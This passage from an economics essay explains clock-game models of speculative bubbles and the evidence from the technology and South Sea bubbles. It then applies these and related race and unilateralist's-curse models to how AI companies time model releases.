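4. The price is the total money bid divided by the number of shares offered.

The boom starts with good news that makes the asset worth more than investors can yet pay. If a tenth of investors need cash in each period and sell their shares, the other nine tenths spend their income on those shares, so a share costs nine times one investor's income for that period. The price therefore grows at the same rate as investors' income. It reaches the asset's true value at the turning point and then rises above it.

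Investors fall into N equal groups, and each group gets its signal one period after the previous group. Suppose every group plans to wait τ periods after its signal before selling. When the first group sells, it adds shares to the market and withdraws money from it. With 100 groups, this leaves the price about 9 per cent below its usual path. Everybody can then work out the turning point, and the price falls to the true value in the next period. Those who bought in the period of the first sale take a loss because they placed their orders before they saw the dip.

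The losers here are rational investors who accepted a gamble and turned out to be late. The theorems against speculation among rational traders don't rule this out, because investors who need cash have a reason to trade other than betting on the price.

### How fast the price must grow

A price that reveals the first sale makes waiting much more dangerous. One period before her planned sale, an investor who has seen no dip knows that her group is either first or second in line. If it is second, the crash starts now. With a 1 per cent chance of the turning point arriving in each period, the risk is just over one half. Write x for the growth of the price relative to a safe investment, G/R, and λ for the chance of the turning point, as before. Araujo and Doblas-Madrid's condition for waiting is then

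1 ≤ [x^(−(τ + 1)) + (1 − λ)x] / (2 − λ).

The first term in the brackets is what she keeps if the crash comes, and the second is what she gains if it doesn't. At 2 per cent growth a period, the condition fails for any wait of one period or more. Investors can wait one period at 80 per cent growth, two at 90 per cent, and five if the price doubles each period. Once growth is slightly above 100 per cent, waiting is worth the risk even if a crash would destroy the entire price, so only the asset's end date limits the wait.

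Any waiting time up to the limit is an equilibrium if all investors share it, because an investor always wants to sell when her own group does, since the group's sales will reveal the bubble.

As in the large crowd with visible moves, the first sale is enough to start a rush. Doblas-Madrid's model addresses this by adding random noise to prices. A dip may then mean only that more investors than usual needed cash, so the first groups can sell without being detected. If noise hid the sales completely until the 45th group sold, the risk in the last period before an investor's sale would fall from one half to roughly 2.7 per cent, close to the hazard rate in the original model. Real noise would hide sales less reliably, but the calculation shows how strongly the risk depends on it.

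Abreu and Brunnermeier had expected their main results to survive if prices were noisy, although they did not model that case.

### Where the money comes from

Investors' money grows in the 2012 model for reasons outside it. In *Credit-Fuelled Bubbles*, Doblas-Madrid and Lansing (2014) explain the growth with borrowing. Lenders accept the asset as security and lend up to a fraction φ of its market value, so a higher price allows more borrowing, which raises the price again. After some time the price settles at the growth factor

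G = φ(1 − θ)/(2θ) · [1 + √(1 − 4θR/φ)].

If a fifth of investors need cash in each period and the safe return is 2 per cent, raising the lending limit from 85 to 90 per cent of the asset's value increases G from 2.04 to 2.35. Looser lending therefore makes bubbles grow faster and last longer, and higher interest rates have the opposite effect.

In a later version of the paper, Doblas-Madrid and Lansing (2016) keep φ low enough that lenders never lose money. Investors in the model bear all their own losses and still ride the bubble. This excludes a rival explanation of bubbles, in which people overpay for assets because lenders would bear some of the losses.

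A steady growth rate exists in the 2014 formula only if φ is at least 4θR, which implies that G is at least one and a half times the safe return. Growth this fast makes sense only if a period is long. Internet shares returned more than 1,000 per cent in the two years to February 2000, according to Kaizoji and Sornette (2008) in *Market Bubbles and Crashes*, so a growth factor above two is possible if a period lasts a year. But the groups would then learn of the overpricing a year apart, and the news would take a decade to reach ten of them. Models without noise can explain why rational investors ride a bubble at all, but they fit actual markets badly.

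Another weak point is the model's assumption that buyers commit before they see the price, since real buyers can usually see it first. *Rational Expectations Fools' Bubbles* replaces this assumption with ordinary market clearing, in which the price adjusts until supply equals demand. In that setting, uncertainty about several things at once is enough to stop backward induction.

### A turning point with a fixed distance to the end

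The original model also assumes that a bubble that hasn't already burst ends a fixed time after the turning point, whether that point comes early or late. In Araujo and Doblas-Madrid's model, an asset makes a single payment at an unknown maturity date, and the payment is larger the later it comes. They show that the time between the turning point and maturity is constant only if the payment grows with delay at the same rate as investors' money.

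If the payment grows faster, assets that mature later are overpriced for less time. In one example, the earliest possible maturity date is period 100 and the payment grows at double speed (D = G², with a safe return of zero). An asset that matures in period 100 is overpriced from the start and can be ridden for 100 periods. One that matures in period 150 becomes overpriced only in period 100, which leaves 50 periods. One that matures in period 200 or later is never overpriced. A rule such as "wait 20 periods after the signal" no longer suits everyone, because some traders don't have 20 periods. A better rule counts backwards from the trader's own signal about the maturity date.

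If the payment grows more slowly than investors' money, late bubbles can arise more easily. The extreme case is an asset that never pays anything, such as Araujo and Doblas-Madrid's example of meme coins, cryptocurrencies that surge in price and then disappear. Everyone knows that such a coin is worthless, and everyone knows that everyone knows. A bubble is still possible if traders have different private signals about when it will end, provided the price grows fast enough to compensate for the risk of losing everything. With the numbers above, the price would have to slightly more than double each period.

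A bubble can therefore survive common knowledge of the overpricing, as long as traders don't share a date for the crash.

### Disagreeing about the end

In *Diagnostics of Rational Expectation Financial Bubbles with Stochastic Mean-Reverting Termination Times*, Lin and Sornette (2009) model professionals who all recognise the bubble and disagree only about when it will end. Each joins it with her own estimate of the end date, and the estimates are right on average.

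The price in this model grows faster and faster, because high prices attract more buying. Without random disturbances it follows

p(t) = K(t_c − t)^(−β),

where t_c is the critical time at which the formula would make the price infinite. With β equal to 1, the price doubles whenever the remaining time halves. Growth is 1 per cent a period when 100 periods remain and 10 per cent when ten remain. The critical time itself wanders at random around an average, so nobody can read it off the price exactly.

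Because traders have different estimates, they leave at different times, and the bubble survives almost until its theoretical end. The sell-out condition suggests that it lasts this long because the reward for holding on rises along with the hazard rate as the end approaches.

Lin and Sornette support their choice with reports that hedge funds recognised past bubbles and were mainly unsure how long they would last. Druckenmiller described his mistake the same way. For the waiting problem, though, the two kinds of disagreement can be equivalent. In Araujo and Doblas-Madrid's benchmark, the distance from turning point to maturity is fixed. If that distance is 100 periods, waiting 30 periods after a signal of the turning point is the same plan as selling 70 periods before the signalled maturity. The difference matters only when the distance varies.

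Lin and Sornette also test for accelerating growth in American and Hong Kong share indices up to 2008, and conclude that advance warning of crashes is feasible. The tests provide evidence about how prices moved, but not about why professionals failed to sell. If the warnings were reliable and traders used them, their estimates of when the bubble will end would move closer together, reducing the disagreement that sustains it.

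### Traders who arrive during the bubble

In Tangpi and Wang's model, traders join during the bubble instead of owning the asset from the start. In one of their examples, the growth rate is proportional to the share of traders who have already joined. If entry is spread evenly over 90 periods and growth reaches 2 per cent once all have joined, the bubble part of the price rises by 57 per cent in the first 45 periods and almost quadruples in the next 45. A trader who joins just after a large crowd has missed much of the gain.

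Traders in this model can't all leave at once. Each chooses how fast to sell, up to a maximum speed, and selling quickly is expensive. Their selling bursts the bubble when the average holding of those who have joined falls to a threshold.

Entry is more realistic than in the original model, but traders still don't choose when to enter. Tangpi and Wang draw the entry times at random and leave entry that depends on the price to a companion paper. They also assume that the bubble starts at a known time and that everyone knows how entry times are distributed. In a large crowd, a trader can therefore work out how many people joined before her. This removes the uncertainty about one's place in the queue that defines a clock game, so we learn more from the model about how crowds leave a bubble than about why private signals delay them.

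### Why global games give no shortcut

Economists usually analyse coordination under private information with global games. In a typical example, speculators decide once whether to attack a currency, and an attack succeeds if enough of them join. With full information there are two equilibria, one in which everybody attacks and one in which nobody does. A little private uncertainty about the state of the economy leaves only one equilibrium. The method works because each speculator has more reason to attack when others do.

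Abreu and Brunnermeier give two reasons why it fails for bubbles. Traders compete for a limited number of places, and a trader may have more reason to sell when others sell later, because of what she infers from the bubble's survival. The example with a window of 90 periods, where half the traders can burst the bubble, shows how strong the second effect is. In this example, a trader who heard in period 150 is deciding whether to sell in period 160.

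If all the others sell as soon as they receive their signals, a trader who sees the bubble survive to period 160 knows that the turning point came after period 115. She faces a 3.4 per cent risk of a crash each period and is roughly indifferent between holding and selling.

Suppose the others all hold until period 160, when everyone who has heard sells. She learns nothing from the bubble's survival so far. There is a 71 per cent chance that at least half of the traders have heard by then, in which case the bubble bursts that day, so she would much rather sell just before it.

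In a global game, even a tiny amount of private information reduces several equilibria to one. The bubble model, by contrast, already has only one equilibrium without private information, and the bubble grows gradually as the window widens from zero.

Morris's workers with unsynchronised clocks, by contrast, do fit the global-games method, because they aren't rivals and learn nothing from the passage of time.

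### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

The best-known market evidence comes from Brunnermeier and Nagel's *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004). American regulators require investment managers with more than $100 million in US shares to report their holdings every quarter. Brunnermeier and Nagel used these reports to follow 53 hedge fund managers, including Soros and Tiger, from 1998 to 2000. They left out 18 others who mainly ran mutual funds.

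In lecture slides summarising the results, Brunnermeier reports that hedge funds held a larger share of their portfolios in expensive technology stocks than the market as a whole did. They tended to reduce their holdings of a stock before its price collapsed, and moved into others that were still rising. A hypothetical fund that copied their technology holdings would have outperformed the average for the same kind of stock.

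Limits on short selling (selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall) don't easily explain these findings. Such limits can keep a sceptic from betting against a stock, but they don't explain why she would own more of it than other investors. Optimism would explain the large holdings but not the well-timed sales. Brunnermeier concludes that the funds knew about the bubble and held the stocks to profit while prices rose, and that this supports models of bubble timing.

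The evidence has gaps. The reports leave out short positions, so a fund that owned some technology shares may have been betting against others. They are also quarterly, so they don't show the order in which traders sold within a quarter, and a clock game depends on that order. Kaizoji and Sornette add that the evidence could be partly circular, because unsuccessful hedge funds tend to close and drop out of view. Many of the funds that survive a bubble will therefore appear to have timed it well.

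Even if the funds did ride the bubble knowingly, they needn't have been unsure when other funds would sell. Kaizoji and Sornette describe an older model, by De Long and colleagues, in which professionals buy on good news because they expect less sophisticated investors to follow the rising price, and then sell to them at a profit. Abreu and Brunnermeier's model also predicts that professionals will buy overpriced shares and sell before the fall, but in theirs the professionals delay selling because they don't know when other professionals will sell. To tell the models apart, one would need to know when each manager first thought the price was too high and whether those who realized it later also sold later, which holdings alone don't show.

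### Could sceptics have bet against the bubble?

The role of short selling in the technology bubble is still disputed. When internet companies went public, their founders and early investors usually had to keep their shares for at least six months. As much as 80 per cent of the shares were locked up, which left few to borrow for short selling. Shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars became free to trade in the spring of 2000, just as prices collapsed.

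A sceptic who can't borrow shares can make a similar bet with options. Buying the right to sell a stock and selling someone else the right to buy it has nearly the same effect as selling the stock short. Option and share prices should therefore be consistent, unless something prevents people from trading on the difference. Ofek and Richardson studied 9,026 pairs of options from February 2000 and found inconsistent prices for 36 per cent of internet stocks and 23.8 per cent of others. They took this as a sign that short selling was difficult.

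Kaizoji and Sornette contrast this with work by Battalio and Schultz, who used prices recorded during the trading day. The earlier data had paired option quotes from two minutes after the market closed with share prices that could be much older. When Battalio and Schultz compared prices available to traders at the same moment, almost all the disagreements disappeared. They concluded that even small investors could have bet against internet stocks cheaply. Schultz later found that stocks whose supply was still locked up did worse than those whose supply was growing, which is some evidence against the idea that the large increase in new shares caused the crash.

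If Battalio and Schultz are right, short-selling limits did not keep prices high. But this doesn't show that traders were riding the bubble. Battalio and Schultz suggest that the overpricing was less obvious at the time than it is now. Kaizoji and Sornette report an estimate that internet shares cost 605 times the earnings implied by the companies' revenues. To justify that price, the sector would have had to beat normal returns by about 40 per cent a year for ten years. Some investors may have believed it would, though this looks absurd in hindsight. A lack of bets against the price is consistent with both sincere optimism and the bubble model, in which professionals could make such bets but choose not to.

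### Careers

Fund managers also risk their jobs by staying out of a rising market. Julian Robertson of the Tiger Fund refused to buy technology stocks, and the fund closed because its returns couldn't keep up. Abreu and Brunnermeier quote an analyst who said "they carried him out feet first" about Robertson and also about Druckenmiller, who had ridden the bubble.

Abreu and Brunnermeier mention in a footnote how to include this pressure. Suppose a manager loses the equivalent of a fraction k of the price for every period she is out of the market while the bubble grows. The hazard rate at which she sells should then rise to (g − r + k)/β. (The footnote prints a minus sign before k, which would describe a reward for staying out.)

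Even a small penalty makes traders wait much longer. With a window of 90 periods and the other numbers as before, they wait 19.5 periods when k is zero and 34.8 when k is 0.2 per cent of the price per period. Career pressure and uncertainty about rivals therefore reinforce each other. If hedge funds, whose clients can leave, stay in a bubble for a long time, that is not evidence for either explanation over the other.

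### A bank in the South Sea bubble

An investor that trades with its own money provides a cleaner test. Peter Temin and Hans-Joachim Voth studied Hoare's, a London bank that traded South Sea Company shares during the bubble of 1720. In *Riding the South Sea Bubble* (2004), they use its record of daily trades to argue that the bank knew the shares were overpriced, bought them anyway and made a profit.

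Temin and Voth find that neither limits on short selling nor conflicts between managers and clients constrained the bank. This rules out two of the rival explanations more convincingly than the hedge fund data do. Temin and Voth think informed investors may attack a bubble only when some event lets them act together, as in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. But the bank's trades would look much the same if it had simply expected enthusiastic investors to keep buying. The evidence also comes from a single bank that did well.

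During the same bubble, Isaac Newton sold his shares in April 1720 at a profit of £3,500, but he later bought again and lost £20,000. In the basic bubble model, a trader who has sold stays out until the crash, so Newton seems to have changed his mind rather than followed a plan.

### Bubbles from mistaken beliefs

Two newer theories explain bubbles without a timing game. In *Extrapolation and Bubbles*, Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2016) assume that investors expect past price rises to continue, so good news can set off a large bubble. In *Diagnostic Bubbles*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018) assume that investors overreact to news when they form expectations. Prices in their model first rise too little, then overshoot and finally crash.

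The shape of the price path doesn't distinguish these theories from a timing game. The rational investors in Doblas-Madrid's model produce the same three phases, because at first they don't have enough money to bid the price up to the asset's true value.

Trading volume is a more promising way to tell the two theories apart. Barberis and colleagues predict that it rises with past returns. In the simplest bubble model with a 90-period window, professionals sell nothing for the first 19.5 periods after the turning point, then sell at a steady rate until the crash, however fast the price has been rising. Both theories may be partly right, since investors who extrapolate could be the behavioural traders the professionals sell to.

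## Writing AI release decisions as a clock game

Suppose four companies have each built an AI model with the same new ability, such as finding security flaws in software, and each must decide when to release it to the public. To treat this as a clock game, we take release as the move and have to specify the turning point, the signal, the gain from waiting, the slots and the latecomer's payoff. Nobody has measured any of these for AI, and some may not exist.

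### What each part would be

Releasing a model before the turning point would be a mistake, perhaps because attackers could use the model before software makers have fixed the flaws it finds. A turning point of that kind depends on the outside world, so it is the same for all four companies. If the obstacle is that a company's own model is unreliable, each company has its own turning point rather than a shared one.

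The signal would come from staff using the model at work and from evaluations, which test what the model can do and how safely it does it. Companies can keep what they learn to themselves, so the signal could plausibly be private. But a clock game also requires that no signal come before the turning point and that everyone know how long the awareness window is. A wrong test result could give a company the signal too early, and the company has no obvious way to know how much later the slowest rival might receive it.

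A company also decides how much to test. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) models two players who can pay for private information before taking a risky action. Players who start out fairly optimistic gather less information and act sooner if they fear the other will act first. So a company that releases soon after its tests may have tested very little.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, cites a figure that gives a rough idea of how long the awareness window might be. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But this is a lag between public releases, while the awareness window depends on when each company privately learns that the time has come.

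Waiting would make a product better or safer, but probably not at a constant rate. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that safety research has diminishing returns, so that the chance that a system is safe after t weeks is 1 − e^(−at). If a is 5 per cent a week, the first ten weeks raise that chance from zero to 39 per cent, and the next ten add only 24 percentage points. Companies can also keep improving many products after release, which makes waiting less valuable.

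The slots are the hardest part of the clock game to match to AI releases. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied three releases using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps call models from many companies. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its own Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of rival companies' models didn't visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained users within weeks without an obvious loss to anyone else, so none of the three releases seems to have used up a slot.

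Fradkin also found that four popular apps each used a mix of models, which leaves room for latecomers. More recent OpenRouter data suggest that most apps use only one. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8 per cent of applications used two or more models in the latest month. A latecomer would have to win the others away from a rival. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) find that some early groups of users stay far longer than later ones. This could be a reward for the model that arrives first, but it could also mean that the keenest users arrive first. These findings describe only part of the market, because OpenRouter's data exclude activity in companies' own apps, such as ChatGPT.

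| Part of the game | Status | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Turning point shared by all | Doubtful | Costs and earnings of similar releases before and after a candidate date |
| Private signal | Plausible | Each company's dated test results for the same ability |
| Window of known length | Unknown | Time between the first and last company to pass the same test |
| Gain from waiting | Plausible, but slowing | Fall in failures, or rise in user ratings, per week of delay |
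| Limited slots | Unknown | Earnings of the first, second and third releases of similar quality |
| Loss to latecomers | Doubtful | A late release's earnings compared with those of an equally good early one |
| Move hard to take back | Plausible for downloadable models, doubtful for hosted ones | How often companies withdraw a model, and at what cost |

### A worked example with invented numbers

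The result of the hidden-move formula depends heavily on the unknown entries. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the four companies receive their signals over 26 weeks, waiting adds 2 per cent a week to the value of a release, and the turning point has a 1 per cent chance of arriving each week.

If the first release takes the whole gain, there is one slot. The two Kummer functions are then M(1, 4, 0.26) = 1.0685 and M(1, 4, −0.26) = 0.9382, and the delay is

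τ = 50 · ln[0.01 × 0.9382 / (0.02 − 0.01 × 1.0685)] = 0.36 weeks,

or about two and a half days. The next table adds the results for two and three slots, and then changes one assumption at a time.

| Slots | Hazard rate at release, per week | Delay in weeks | If waiting earns 4% a week | If the window is 52 weeks | If latecomers keep half the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 8.3 |
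| 2 | 8.1% | 1.2 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 21.0 |
| 3 | 5.6% | 2.5 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 42.9 |

With one slot, a company that has just received its signal would lose about 12 per cent of the product's value if a rival released first. At a hazard rate of 15.6 per cent a week, its expected loss from waiting is 1.9 per cent a week, almost as much as the 2 per cent it gains. Companies therefore delay little when only the first release is rewarded, and doubling the growth rate or the window doesn't change that much.

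The last column changes the game by letting latecomers keep half of the growth since the turning point, which halves the loss from being late. With one slot, the delay rises from a few days to eight weeks. If latecomers kept more than about 87 per cent of the growth, companies would wait indefinitely even with one slot. The share latecomers keep therefore matters more than the exact length of the window, and the OpenRouter evidence suggests that this share may be large.

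The example also shows why a slow release is poor evidence of strategic waiting. The first of four signals arrives 5.2 weeks after the turning point on average. With one slot, the first release comes 5.6 weeks after the turning point, so nearly all of the delay passes before anyone knows the turning point has come.

Although releases are public, the hidden-move formula is more accurate if a launch takes weeks to prepare and the remaining slots fill sooner than that. Companies then in effect choose their dates without seeing their rivals' choices. The formula for visible moves assumes that a company can launch on the day it sees a rival do so. It gives first-mover delays of 0.4, 4.2 and 17.8 weeks for one, two and three slots.

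### When each company has its own clock

Economists have separate models for players who become ready at different times for reasons of their own. *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) studies two competitors who enter the game at random, secret moments. Each learns of the other's presence only when the other moves, which ends the game. This private information reduces the pressure to move first, so the players compete away less of the prize. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) applies a similar game to scientists who make private breakthroughs and then decide how long to let an idea mature before publishing. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) lets the private information change over time, as it does when competitors keep improving their inventions.

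Players in these games may also wait after a private event, so a wait alone can't show that AI companies are in a clock game. The difference is in what companies learn from a rival's release. In a clock game, they all learn that the turning point has come. If each company has its own clock, they learn only that one rival was ready, so a company whose model still fails its safety tests gets no reassurance about that model.

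Companies also release new models several times a year, so a company that misses one opportunity can compete for the next and loses less by being late. Because it faces the same rivals each time, it can punish or reward them for what they did last time. Regrouping the students in the Berkeley experiment was meant to prevent this.

### Releases in stages

A player in a clock game moves once, but a company can release a model to some people before others. For instance, OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing GPT-2. Two papers from 2026 examine how long such a staged release should last when the model can help people both attack and defend software.

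Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model a company that gives a new AI model to defenders at once and to everyone else some weeks later. Until then, attackers have to use the previous model. A defender must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. An attacker needs only to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or to work backwards from a shipped patch. Shipping always succeeds, and every other step has a weekly probability of success. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play a panel of five security experts and estimate these probabilities from benchmark results.

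For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and its more capable Claude Mythos Preview, the estimates imply these average times for a single flaw, if the attacker doesn't work backwards from a patch:

| Who has the newer model | Attacker is ready after | Patch ships after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Defenders finish first only if they alone have the newer model. Giving it to both sides speeds up attackers more than defenders, because defenders have more steps to complete.

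The company in the model weighs this protection against a fixed cost for every week of delay. Its best choice is a window of 12 weeks if there is one flaw to fix and 24 weeks if there are two. When Landolt and colleagues randomly varied the panel's estimates, some defender-first window beat immediate release in 80 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of models compared.

The case for some head start is therefore stronger than the case for 24 weeks. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values and picked one for which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. They also leave competition between companies to future work. In a clock game, the weekly cost of waiting depends on what rivals plan.

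Commey adds the possibility that attackers find a substitute before the window ends, for example by stealing a model, copying a hosted one through its answers or using a competitor's release. A window gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they deploy their protection before attackers have a substitute and before the public release. If attackers find one at rate a, defenders deploy at rate d and the window lasts W, the chance of success is

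d/(a + d) · [1 − e^(−(a + d)W)].

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for attackers (a) and 2.5 a year for defenders (d). At these rates, a 24-week window succeeds 58 per cent of the time, and an unlimited one only 72 per cent. If attackers are quick (a = 4) and defenders slow (d = 0.5), a one-year window succeeds 11 per cent of the time.

We can add competition back by treating a rival's release as the substitute. In the one-slot example, the hazard rate at the moment of release was 15.6 per cent a week. If that rate stayed constant, a 24-week window would succeed only 23 per cent of the time, even without theft or copying. A company that plans its window as if it had no rivals could badly overestimate the protection the window provides.

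Commey compares the defender-first window with permanent hosted access, downloadable weights with safeguards, and downloadable weights with few restrictions. Each is the best policy for society under some assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, safeguarded weights are best in 44 per cent and the window in 31 per cent. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen. Permanent hosted access is best in 8 per cent of combinations when the ranges are narrow and 32 per cent when they are wide. Commey lists six inputs that nobody has measured, including the time attackers need to find a substitute and the time defenders need to turn access into working protection.

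Staging also makes waiting harder to distinguish from moving. A company that sells hosted access to selected customers earns money while it holds back the full release, whether or not the restriction protects anyone. Commey points out that such a company may restrict access for longer than society would want. Another may release too early to undercut a competitor's product, because other people bear most of the harm from misuse.

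### A plain race

The simplest rival to the clock game is a race in which nobody has a private signal. In Tan's version, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that could do all human mental work. The system is worth V if it is safe, which has probability π. The leader pays a cost I to deploy it and gets a share 1 − S of the value, while the follower gets S. If the system is unsafe, both suffer a loss D. Their expected payoffs are:

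Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each player deploys as soon as leading is better than following. A catastrophe would harm both players equally, so it doesn't affect this comparison, and the race ends when V reaches I / ((1 − 2S)π). Deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). When V is between these two values, the players deploy despite expecting a loss.

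Suppose that deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the follower gets a tenth of the value and each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The players deploy once the system is worth 15.6, although they expect a loss from deploying until it is worth 41.7. Raising the catastrophe loss to 200 raises this break-even value to 69.4, but the players still deploy at 15.6. Giving the follower a larger share works better. With a 40 per cent share and a catastrophe loss of 100, both thresholds are 62.5, so nobody deploys at an expected loss.

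The argument depends on Tan's assumption that if a player holds back, the rival deploys an equally risky system at the same moment. If holding back instead means that nobody deploys this week, it avoids the catastrophe for now, and D no longer cancels. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, and contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players decide before the race starts and restraint can be stable. In a clock game, a company that waits usually gets another week in which no rival moves.

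A plain race can also produce a cluster of releases. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, study firms that all have the same information and whose cost of investing falls over time. With three firms, if being second is much more profitable than being third, firms compete to be second and the second investment comes early. To have the market to itself for a while, a firm would have to invest even earlier, at a higher cost. If a monopoly earns little more than sharing the market with one rival, no firm does this, and the first two invest together.

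### Waiting to see how others fare

A company may also hold back to learn from its rivals. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2025) combines this motive with a race to move first. It cites Krieger's finding that drug companies are more likely to abandon a project after a rival with similar technology drops out, even though they then have less competition.

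In their model, a product is either sound or flawed, and each firm may privately discover the flaw. Suppose two companies start out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely, and any flaw has so far had a 50 per cent chance of showing up in each company's tests. A company that has found nothing should put the chance that the product is sound at 67 per cent, based on its own tests alone. If companies always publish any flaw they find and neither has published one, the chance rises to 80 per cent.

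Now suppose the two companies keep failures secret and each plans to release today if it has found no flaw. If both try to release, chance decides which gets in first. The company that gets in first should put the chance of a sound product at only 57 per cent, because its rival may have dropped out after finding a flaw. Economists call this a winner's curse. It gives a company a reason to keep testing despite the pressure to release before its rival.

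A rival's silence here therefore suggests that the product may be flawed, whereas in a clock game it suggests that the turning point is recent and few companies have received the signal.

### The most optimistic judge

In the remaining account, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. When each relies on her own judgement, the action goes ahead if the most optimistic of them thinks it is a good idea. The paper calls the resulting bias towards action the unilateralist's curse, and it requires neither a race nor a clock.

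Suppose a release has a true value of −1, and each company's estimate of that value contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each company then has a 16 per cent chance of mistaking the release for a beneficial one. With N companies, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.841^N, which is about 50 per cent for four companies and 58 per cent for five. The outcome depends on the highest estimate instead of the average, so a harmful release can happen even though no company is reckless or biased.

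Each company could compensate for this bias by requiring a higher estimate before it acts, because its opinion matters only when all the others are less optimistic. If the true values of possible releases are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each company should act only on estimates above 0.54 when there are two companies, and above 1 when there are four. With four companies, this cuts the chance of the harmful release from 50 to 9 per cent, while a release whose true value is +1 would still go ahead 94 per cent of the time. Companies could also pool their evidence, take a majority vote or let one of them decide. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, although that person's mistakes would go unchecked.

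One objection is that people who defied their peers have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote could include outsiders. They also suggest that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful corrective. This defence of unilateral action seems weak for AI releases, because companies also have commercial reasons to release.

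Tan presents a related effect as a formal version of the curse. If a player believes its own system is safer than its rival's, it has an extra reason to deploy first. Suppose the follower gets nothing and the other numbers are as before. A player who thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 per cent would deploy at any value above zero, whereas it would deploy only above 12.5 if it thought both were equally safe. This differs from the problem Bostrom and colleagues model, in which the value of an action doesn't depend on who takes it and nobody gains by being first.

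### How to tell the models apart

Counting companies doesn't help much in telling the models apart, because adding companies makes early action more likely in all of them. In a clock game, players wait less when more of them compete for the same number of slots. In Bobtcheff and colleagues' race with published failures, companies invest earlier when more of them are learning. When more companies judge whether to release, there is a greater chance that one of them will. The models differ more in who goes first, how the others respond and what happens when companies share information.

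| | Clock game | Plain race | Waiting to learn | Unilateralist's curse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who releases first | The company that received its signal first | Any company, once public conditions favour leading | A company that has found no flaw | The company with the most favourable estimate |
| What others do before they know how the first release went | Release at once if they can and slots remain | Follow when their own profits justify it | Wait for the results | Keep their own opinions |
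| What happens if companies share dated test results | Delays shrink | Nothing changes | Sound products come out sooner and companies drop flawed ones | Fewer harmful releases |

The first two rows require private records of when each company passed its tests, how good it thought the release would be, and when it decided on a date. Without them, a company that released early because it received its signal early looks the same as one that was merely optimistic.

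The third row could be the basis of an experiment. An institute that tests models from several companies could, with their consent, share dated results among them for some abilities and not for others. It could then compare how long companies wait after passing a test, and how many cancel a release, in the two cases. Companies may have several motives at once, so the result would show which is strongest for a given kind of ability.

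The answer would matter for policy, because pooling evidence is one remedy for the unilateralist's curse but would make companies release sooner in a clock game. In the worked example with three slots, telling all four companies at the same moment that the turning point has come would eliminate the delay of two and a half weeks.

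## Checking the AI release record for cascades

If one AI release sets off another, some developer should have moved its planned release date earlier because a rival had released first. The strongest evidence would be the original and revised dates, along with the developer's own explanation for the change. A promise to hurry that gives no dates is weaker evidence, as is a press report of a changed plan that the developer denies. Two releases in the same week are not evidence by themselves.

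### Why releases bunch together anyway

Developers release models so often that some will come out close together by chance. Suppose three developers each release twelve models a year, on random working days. When one of them releases a model, there is a 9 per cent chance that a rival releases one the same day, and a 26 per cent chance that a rival releases one within one working day before or after. Each developer would therefore have about three releases a year that fall within a working day of a rival's, even if none of them reacted to the others.

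Almost any Google release in November 2025 would have fallen close to an OpenAI one. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the day after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and Willison called the timing interesting in *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.1 a week before Codex-Max, and it released GPT-5.2 three weeks after.

Release dates aren't random either. Developers avoid the same holidays and aim for the same conferences and advertising events. They also get access to new chips and published research at about the same time. Firms in a plain race can also invest at the same time without reacting to one another.

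The order of release doesn't show who reacted to whom, because launch plans leak. A developer that learns a rival's launch date can respond by releasing first.

### GPT-4 and Google's response to ChatGPT

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI worried that the launch could prompt its rivals to race. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the model's safety document, calls this "acceleration risk" and warns that racing could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and lead to more powerful AI sooner. It gives this risk as one reason OpenAI spent six months on safety work before the launch.

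OpenAI also recruited people with good records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the launch, such as its timing and publicity, would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch more quietly than GPT-3's would each reduce acceleration.

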